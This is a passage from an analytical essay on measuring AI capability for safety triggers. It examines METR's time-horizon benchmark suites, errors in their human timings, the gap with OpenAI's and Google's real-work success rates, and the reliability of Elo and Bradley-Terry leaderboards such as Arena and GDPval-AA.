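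Testing is also slow. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs for each model should finish in about a day, but it has to restart some when the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Its staff also check whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens on a long task fails for a reason unrelated to its ability, which lowers its measured time horizon.

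METR can therefore postpone saturation but not avoid it. Unlike the makers of fixed-ceiling benchmarks, it can build a new suite that continues the old scale in hours, though with some mismatch where the two suites meet. But if the horizon grows tenfold a year, keeping the same number of properly timed tasks just above the best model's horizon takes ten times as many human hours each year as the year before. At that rate, making the longest tasks four times longer delays saturation by two doublings, or about seven months. Before long METR will have to rely almost entirely on estimated times, accept fewer long tasks, or stop reporting a horizon for the strongest models.

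### Higher success rates

Reporting the horizon at a higher success rate is an easier way to keep it within the range the task suite can measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, and TH1.1 still has plenty of tasks longer than that. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about seven months to reach 16 hours. A company whose trigger used the 80% horizon would thus have had a usable measurement in May 2026, when the 50% horizon was already reported as "at least 16 hours".

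Measuring the time horizon at 99% success would delay the ceiling for longer, but it would need a different kind of task suite. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, says it would require about 300 diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. Simple arithmetic also gives about 300 as the fewest tasks on which a perfect record would establish 99% success with the usual 95% confidence. A model that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of solving all 300 tasks (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

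Each of these bands needs 300 tasks, which is more than the whole of TH1.1 contains. Covering the range from one minute to about 16 hours would require ten bands, each twice as long as the one before, and 3,000 tasks in total. Faulty tasks would be an even harder problem. If three tasks in a band of 300 were impossible to solve, a perfect model would score 99%, and no result could show that it was better than that. METR has so far removed or redefined almost one task in three, so it is far from achieving a fault rate well below one in a hundred.

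### Work without an answer key

Software scores TH1.1, so it includes only tasks with a checkable result. Lee points out that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. Models still fail at much of this work, so including it gives evaluators the failures they need but makes the score less definite.

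In its November update, METR included tasks that require judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

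The published account of the evaluation-design results seems inconsistent. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, for example by being worth discussing but not worth running. The second statement is safer to rely on because it quotes METR's own labels. The first is a paraphrase two steps removed from METR, in an article that also gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, when Kwa and colleagues had found about seven.

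Ratings like these show a direction of change but are hard to use as triggers. They cannot support a rate trigger, because nobody can say how many doublings lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above". A level trigger could use the bar itself if the raters hold it steady from year to year. Ratings can also reach the top of the scale. Once most designs clear the bar, the raters need a higher one, and they must be able to recognise work better than their own. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

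A company's own work is another source of tasks, and it renews itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates come from tasks much shorter than 16 hours, the length at which TH1.1 stops measuring well. Success rates vary widely around the average, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He takes this as evidence that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

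The figures show that models have run out of hard tasks on the benchmark but not in the companies' daily work. However, success rates on real work are hard to compare over time, because researchers are likely to hand over harder jobs as their agents improve. This would hold the success rate down while ability rises. A fixed suite avoids this problem because every model attempts the same tasks. Outsiders also cannot rerun OpenAI's tasks on another company's model, so a shared trigger could not easily use them.

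METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

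Interviews with two leading contributors and a separate estimate by an AI model both suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, METR rounds this to about $2,500 but stresses that the number is very uncertain. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The six models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

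An AI that uses its money better gets a higher score, and there is no maximum. The early difficulty is at the low end of the scale. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 against random noise and found that neither model had made real progress. The contest therefore could not distinguish the two models, although GPT-5 had the longer time horizon on TH1.

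## How much do task selection and human timing change the result?

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, it changed the tasks and some of the human times attached to them. The time horizons of the same models moved by as much as 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131.

### The same models on two suites

Besides removing and repairing tasks, METR added 73 new ones and revised the human completion times for 26 existing ones. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the others were no longer available, took too much work to run, or had never been close to the best models of their time.

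| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

From TH1 to TH1.1, the weak models' horizons fell and the strong models' horizons rose, which made the trend line steeper. If every horizon had risen by the same percentage, the doubling time would have stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on TH1 and 59 times on TH1.1. The two models came out 640 days apart, so these ratios imply doubling times of 159 days on TH1 and 109 days on TH1.1.

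Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 could have set off both kinds of trigger. A level trigger set at three hours would have gone off for GPT-5 on TH1.1 but not on TH1. A rate trigger set at a doubling time of less than 150 days since 2023 would also have gone off only on TH1.1. METR points out that the new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but adds that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

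Some of the movement is unrelated to the tasks. METR changed its testing software at the same time, and it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores for only two of the five models, so much of this change is probably ordinary variation between runs.

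### Why new tasks change what is measured

A time horizon depends on the population of tasks as well as the model. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the human task length $t$ at which the model's average chance of success, taken over all tasks of that length in the population, is 50%. A different population gives a different average at every length.

Suppose a suite contains two kinds of task. A model solves 80% of four-hour tasks of the first kind and 20% of the second, and for both kinds, each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. If the suite is split evenly between the two kinds, the model's horizon is four hours. If three quarters of the tasks are of the first kind, the same model's horizon is about ten and a half hours.

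METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says happens when a task pool is updated without rigid selection criteria. It considers TH1.1 a better suite and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

A handful of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon enough to decide whether a trigger goes off. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, and in March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the machine-learning research tasks, of which TH1.1 has only five. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at this kind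 of optimisation work. Still, it would have been reasonable to use only the private tasks, and a level trigger at ten hours would then not have gone off.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, larger than any statistical choice. Its confidence intervals already include this uncertainty and often extend a factor of two in both directions.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

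METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In place of the logarithm of human time they put a flexible curve $f$, which can bend but never go down:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability of one AI and $\beta$ is a slope that all the AIs share. If METR's assumption held, $f$ would be a straight line. It was close to straight except for the nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, which spans almost four doublings of human time.

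A flexible curve always fits old data better, so they also tested whether it predicts new data better. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. By their point estimates, the curve beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The correction therefore matters more for models of GPT-4's strength than for the latest ones. METR had written in January that a flexible curve would be better, but kept the simpler formula partly because it is easy to understand.

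Equal multiples of the horizon are therefore not equal steps in ability, at least if the horizon really is the length of task an AI completes half the time. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' abilities, the $\alpha$ values, and rescaled them, they lay almost exactly on METR's published points, closer than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizon estimates did. METR's straight line uses each AI's results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is too short to shift it much.

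Equal steps on METR's chart turn out to be nearly equal steps in ability, so the flat stretch has distorted the published trend less than it might have, which is good for a rate trigger. The hours on the axis are less trustworthy, which is a problem for a level trigger. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the true relation is curved, METR's estimate should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be a useful measure of ability.

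They assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times mean the same thing throughout, although 29% of the tasks use an expert's value instead of measured times. They do not challenge the exponential growth. They also cannot draw conclusions about tasks longer than 30 hours, where the curve might have another flat stretch or a steep one. The curve's shape there bears directly on TH2.

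### Errors in the human times

The human times are noisy. METR compared people who had done the same task and found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor was four. Averaging three successful attempts narrows the range to a factor of about 1.8. But most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have only an estimated time, which is one reason Cotra considers the latest models' horizons much noisier than those of 2025.

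On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a re-analysis that includes this uncertainty in the estimates of horizons and doubling times. METR treats each human time as exact, but ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks that nobody completed. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%, because independent errors on many tasks largely cancel. If METR's contractors were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by as much as people usually differ from one another, the errors would not cancel and every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon measured at 8 hours could then be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

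The doubling time, by contrast, hardly moved, because the chance of success in the formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon $h$ to the human time $t$. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is also 2.3 times longer, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

Errors in the recorded human times change the doubling time only if the times are off by a different factor for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose the true time is $c\,t^k$, where $t$ is the recorded time. The true horizon is then $c\,h^k$, where $h$ is the measured horizon, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by $k$. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger people, which would cause this kind of error, but he could not test this. If the recorded times were right at one minute and 2.3 times too short at 16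 hours, with the error growing steadily in between, $k$ would be about 1.12, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 117. That difference could decide a close case, but it is too small to turn slow progress into fast progress.

This is a blog post, and its author says AI wrote practically all the code. It covers only the human times, so its reassuring result for doubling times does not extend to the choice of tasks. Switching task suites changed METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%.

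Two further biases affect the horizons in opposite directions. First, METR uses only the times of people who succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, and when ErnestScribbler counted such attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Second, the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be those that METR overestimated, since the extremes of noisy data are usually exaggerated. METR estimated this effect by adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. When METR instead capped all task lengths at 8 hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

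### Objections to the tasks and the people

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to both the tasks and the people who did them. Software scores the tasks, which involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in an environment that doesn't change while the model works. Kwa and colleagues had pointed out these differences from real work themselves. They rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors meant to capture what makes real work harder. Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which he thinks should have been the headline result.

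Those were the models of early 2025. The strongest had a horizon of about an hour, and later models have much longer ones. Kwa and colleagues also reported that models improved at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks. If that still holds, Witkin has shown that the horizons overstate the length of real work tasks that models can do, but not that the trend is wrong.

His objection to the human times is more serious for the hours on the axis. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its staff's professional network. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the original suite, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It also paid by the hour, so slower people earned more. METR in effect addressed the small number of attempts in its study of noise, which found that the times are rough but that reasonable corrections mostly leave the horizons inside their already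 wide intervals.

METR paid people by the hour to complete its tasks, which rewards slow work, but it added two bonuses that partly offset this. People who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that averages four hours, at $75 an hour, someone who succeeds in five hours earns $525, and someone who is fastest at three hours earns $675. But a person who doesn't expect to be the fastest still gains $75 by taking another hour. The hourly pay would make the recorded times too long, while recruiting skilled acquaintances of METR's staff might make them too short. METR's data don't show which effect is larger.

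Witkin also argues that models may have seen the answers. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. METR partly answers this concern by recalculating the horizons from private tasks, which hardly changed most of them. However, METR counts fewer tasks as public than Witkin's figures suggest, so the recalculation may include some tasks he would exclude.

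METR also defends its result by noting that other benchmarks show exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a shorter doubling time. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin replies that these benchmarks share the faults of METR's: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. He is right that agreement between similar tests proves little. But a fault that stays constant cannot produce a rising trend, and of the three he lists, only the companies' training could easily have grown.

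In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but object to using human time to measure their difficulty. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so Marcus and Davis see no sensible place for songwriting on the chart. They believe that one reasonable set of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another could give it a horizon of 20 minutes.

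Part of METR's reply is that it does not claim a model with a two-hour horizon can do everything people do in two hours. Within the software tasks METR selected, the time a task takes people explains most of the variation in models' success, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that the relation is strong there, apart from the flat stretch. The relation is weaker in some other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models, but concluded that the resulting horizons are specific to the benchmark, the human baseline and the mix of attempts.

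Marcus and Davis are right that the measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed its tasks, so a horizon in hours means little without the name of the task suite. Their conclusion that the chart is useless for prediction does not follow, however. A set of tasks that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 20 minutes might give its successors proportionally longer horizons, which would leave the trend the same.

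### Real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can compare these horizons with the work they give their agents. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours doubled to 46% between March and October 2026, and that their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled. The human times for these tasks are themselves estimates, as are most of METR's times for long tasks.

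Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents launched training runs successfully only 35% of the time, although they were good at monitoring them. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

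In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon for real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

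Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in his comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them, so his factor of 33 includes any error in the conversion. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon of 4 hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure, but this compares a model from the spring with the October agents.

Naam's adjustment for bad assignments and faulty tools on the OpenAI side already favours the AI. The largest remaining difference is in whose working times are being estimated. METR's times are for a skilled programmer new to the job, while OpenAI's estimates presumably describe its own researchers. Naam reports that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster than METR's programmer. If the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or about six months at METR's latest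 rate. If experts are only three times faster, an 11-fold gap remains, or a little over a year at the same rate. Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what agents can do on their own at work, but the size of the overstatement depends heavily on how much faster experts are, which nobody has measured well.

An 80% horizon is also especially sensitive to mixed tasks and inaccurate human times. When easy and hard kinds of work are pooled, success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so only very short tasks reach 80%. Noise in the human times has the same effect, and METR thinks this noise has lowered its own 80% horizons by perhaps 20%. OpenAI's work is more varied than METR's suite, and its human times are probably no more accurate.

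The table gives a rough calculation, from OpenAI's figures, of how much this matters for the trend. The calculation uses METR's formula to draw a curve through each month's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. It places each group at the geometric mean of its shortest and longest times (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
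|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed. Its values are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation and could easily be wrong, but they agree with Naam's finding that reliability on real work is improving slowly. On METR's suite, the two horizons have grown at almost the same rate. In this data, agents have improved greatly on long tasks while still failing many short ones, so whether a rate trigger goes off could depend on the success rate it uses.

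There is a plausible reason for the gap to widen. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR's older suites consist entirely of tasks that software can check. OpenAI's data cannot establish whether the gap is widening, because the mix of delegated tasks may have changed in either direction and OpenAI revised its method between its first report in September and the update in November. Google has published figures for only one period, so they cannot show a trend.

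### The level or the trend

The doubling time is less sensitive to these problems than individual horizons are. Timing errors that could more than double or halve a horizon changed the doubling time by less than 10%. When METR changed its task suite, individual models' horizons moved by more than half, but the doubling time since 2023 moved by only a fifth. A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work makes a threshold in hours almost meaningless as a description of what agents can do in an office, but it would not change the doubling time if it stayed constant.

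How fast the horizon doubles depends on how it is defined, even for the same runs by the same models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR hired. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Both the AI and people become less reliable as tasks get longer, and this horizon is the length at which their reliability curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in either one moves the crossing a long way.

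The growth trend is also more certain for the past than for the future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the TH1.1 results and found that they fit the data almost equally well but give very different forecasts. A rate trigger depends only on past growth, but a company that uses the trend to predict when it will reach a level trigger is relying on a forecast that the data don't settle.

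The length of the period over which growth is measured matters most. Suppose the horizon really doubles every four months, and the latest model's reading is off by 55%, the difference between GPT-5's two results. Over three years, with nine true doublings, a doubling time calculated from the first and last models would come out between 3.7 and 4.3 months. Over six months, the same error would give a doubling time between 2.8 and 6.9 months, and a trigger based on so short a period would be no less sensitive to measurement error than one based on the horizon's level.

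## Can Elo-style ratings serve as triggers?

To measure a time horizon, METR has to write tasks, time people on them and check the answers, and all of this gets harder as models improve. Elo-style ratings avoid most of that work. Two models attempt the same task, a judge or the rules of a game determine which did better, and a formula turns many such results into one rating per model. The scale has no maximum, because a new model can always beat the current best.

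An Elo-style rating makes sense as a trigger only if the threshold is a lead over specific older models that remain available, and only if winning the contest requires the dangerous ability. The best-known AI rating partly meets the first condition and barely meets the second.

### From wins to ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his system for chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

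$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

This is the logistic curve with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. The 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of ten to one.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Chess ratings change after every game, and they change more when the result is surprising. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 0.64. If a game can move a rating by at most 32 points, that player gains 11.5 points for a win (32 × 0.36) and loses 20.5 for a defeat (32 × 0.64). Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard for language models, once used this method. Michigan Engineering (2025) notes that its rankings could depend on settings such as how much a single result counts.

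Arena now uses a Bradley-Terry fit, which takes all the results together and looks for the ratings that make them most probable, as METR's fit does for horizons. It maximises

$$\sum_{\text{contests}} \big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the first model won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that this estimate converges to the true ratings, if true ratings exist, while the game-by-game version does not. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a person whose skill changes, but not for a fixed version of a model.

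Suppose A wins 64 of 100 contests against B, B wins 64 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. Chains like this let a leaderboard compare models released years apart.

### How Arena collects votes

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the site when about 100,000 votes were ready for release. Arena, as the site is now called, put the total at more than 5 million in February 2026. Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the procedure in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

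According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Against equally strong opponents, 1,000 votes give a 95% confidence interval of about ±22 points. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of being chosen for a comparison, and the fit reweights the results so that uneven sampling does not bias the ratings. Arena, which was called LMArena for a time, also published its ranking code, including a version of the fit that adjusts for answer style.

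The mix of votes that Arena counts has changed. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between models since March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These chats have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. It added a term to the fit to correct for each of these new biases, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

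### Ratings from work and games

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, computes a rating called GDPval-AA from models' work on 220 professional tasks. The tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval dataset, which covers 44 occupations. One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor. Models have a code environment and web access. An AI judge then compares two models' files without knowing which model made which. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each comparison goes to one of three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for the judges' reliability.

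In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points (±26), followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A nine-point lead means that Claude Opus 5.5 is expected to win 51% of comparisons with Muse Wonder Full. Arena expresses such near-ties as a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst rank a model could have given all the models' confidence intervals. Arena's rule would place Claude Opus 5.5 anywhere from first to sixth in this table.

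Games need no judge. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025, starting with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, but Chessdom reports at least 40 per pair for the first text-only chess ranking. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings in February 2026, when Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which a few hidden "werewolves" try to deceive the other players.

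### Advantages over tests with answers

Elo-style ratings can cover essays, designs and business plans that have no single right answer, because a judge only has to say which of two results is better. The ratings would be of little use, though, if judges mostly rewarded style. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on questions with right answers and found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is good evidence that comparisons can detect correctness, but judges may find errors harder to spot in a business plan than in answers that can be checked.

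New models also keep an Elo-style test difficult, because each strong one becomes a hard opponent for the next, whereas a fixed test runs out of hard questions. A contest gives the most information when the two sides are evenly matched, just as a question does when the chance of success is 50%. To get close matches, Artificial Analysis first samples opponents broadly and then pairs models with similar ratings.

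Ratings are also quick and cheap. Arena's visitors supply the prompts and judgements for free, and about 50 votes between two models are enough to tell a 100-point lead from a tie, though a 10-point lead takes about 4,600. Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its web-development leaderboard on 5 September 2026 and to its text leaderboard on 11 September, within days of the model's release. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes an even cheaper method, introduced in July 2026, in which programs trained on past votes replace the voters.

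### Thresholds need anchors

Elo-style formulas predict results only from the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. A rule such as "act at 1,500 points" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale, and whoever maintains the scale can change which models meet the threshold even if the models stay the same.

Artificial Analysis fixes the GDPval-AA scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. It introduced this anchor in version 2.1, together with the new fit, and noted that scores shifted but the models' order mostly stayed the same. The scale had already been reset once that year, on 15 June, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*. A trigger set at a fixed score would have needed rewriting both times.

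A lead over a named model is a better threshold. A model 300 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wins about 85% of comparisons with it, whatever their ratings on the leaderboard. But the trigger has to name an exact version. The same table lists an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1746, so a trigger that doesn't specify the version could be 146 points off. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the 129 model names in their Arena data because the model behind the name could change.

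Each model attempts each GDPval-AA task once, so an anchor can also do well by luck, which makes every other model's rating too low by the same amount. Using several old models as anchors reduces this error. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that this approach works. In 1.26 million votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024, they found that voters became steadily harsher, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 18 unchanged models that voters judged often, the average rise was 1.40 points a month, which fell to 0.19 after the researchers subtracted the trend estimated from other models' contests.

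Old anchors become less informative as the gap between them and the best models grows. If the latest model were 1,200 points above the anchor, it would lose about one contest in a thousand, so even 6,000 direct contests would leave an interval of about ±140 points around the estimated gap. Spreading the same 6,000 contests over a chain of models 200 points apart would narrow the interval to about ±62. A trigger meant to last for years therefore needs a series of old models that stay available for new contests.

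Commercial leaderboards have little reason to keep the older models that would be useful as anchors. Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, concluded that such retirements contribute to unreliable rankings.

Rate triggers are less exposed to this problem, because a shift of the whole scale cancels out when both models are rated in the same fit. On Arena, the average rating of the models in each month's contests rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024, about 16 points a month. If the best model improved at that rate, it would gain 98 points in six months. With an interval of ±26 on each rating, that gain would be uncertain by about 37 points, so the measured speed could be anywhere from 10 to 22 points a month. A trigger set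 at twice the usual speed, about 33 points a month, would be well outside that range. Over only two months, the same error could produce measured speeds from slightly below zero to about 35 points a month, so the trigger could go off by chance.

### Cycles and copies

A single scale assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every model then wins half of its contests, so all three get the same rating. The ratings predict a 50% chance of winning in each contest, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

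In that case, the ratings depend on which models are in the pool. If someone enters an exact copy of B, A has two opponents it usually beats and C has two that usually beat it. With equal numbers of contests between all pairs, the fit now puts A 35 points above B and 70 above C, although C still beats A 70% of the time. With five Bs in the pool, A is 82 points above B and 164 above C. So A's rating could cross a threshold because a competitor had released several similar models.

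Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, offer two solutions. The first is a multidimensional Elo rating, which gives each model extra numbers that describe its style of play. In the simplest case there are two of them, $u$ and $v$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = r_A - r_B + u_A v_B - v_A u_B$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary rating, in natural-log units. If the three models have equal $r$ and their points $(u, v)$ are equally spaced around a circle of radius 0.99, the formula gives exactly the cycle's 70% win rates. The formula describes the contests correctly, but a trigger needs one number, and a threshold on $r$ alone leaves out the part of the results that $u$ and $v$ explain.

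Their second solution, Nash averaging, is unaffected by copies. Imagine two players who each choose a model to enter in a contest. The equilibrium is the mix of choices at which neither player can gain by choosing differently, and each model's score is its average result against that mix. In the cycle, each of the three models makes up a third of the mix, and a copy of B shares B's third, so the scores stay equal. The method has a serious drawback as a trigger, because once one model beats all the others, its score can't rise however far ahead it gets. The mix then consists of that model alone, so its score is its result against itself, which is always 50%.

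*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found cycles among chess players grouped by rating, with the most at middling strength and fewer at the extremes. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly transitive but not additive, meaning that the better player usually wins but the leads don't add up as Elo's formula requires. Even without cycles, that would be enough to distort a long chain of comparisons back to an old anchor.

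On a leaderboard based on votes, cycles could also come from differences between voters. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticises combined rankings for assuming that all users have the same preferences. Such disagreement matters more for closely matched models at the top than for large differences in ability, on which most voters will agree.

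### When judges see no difference

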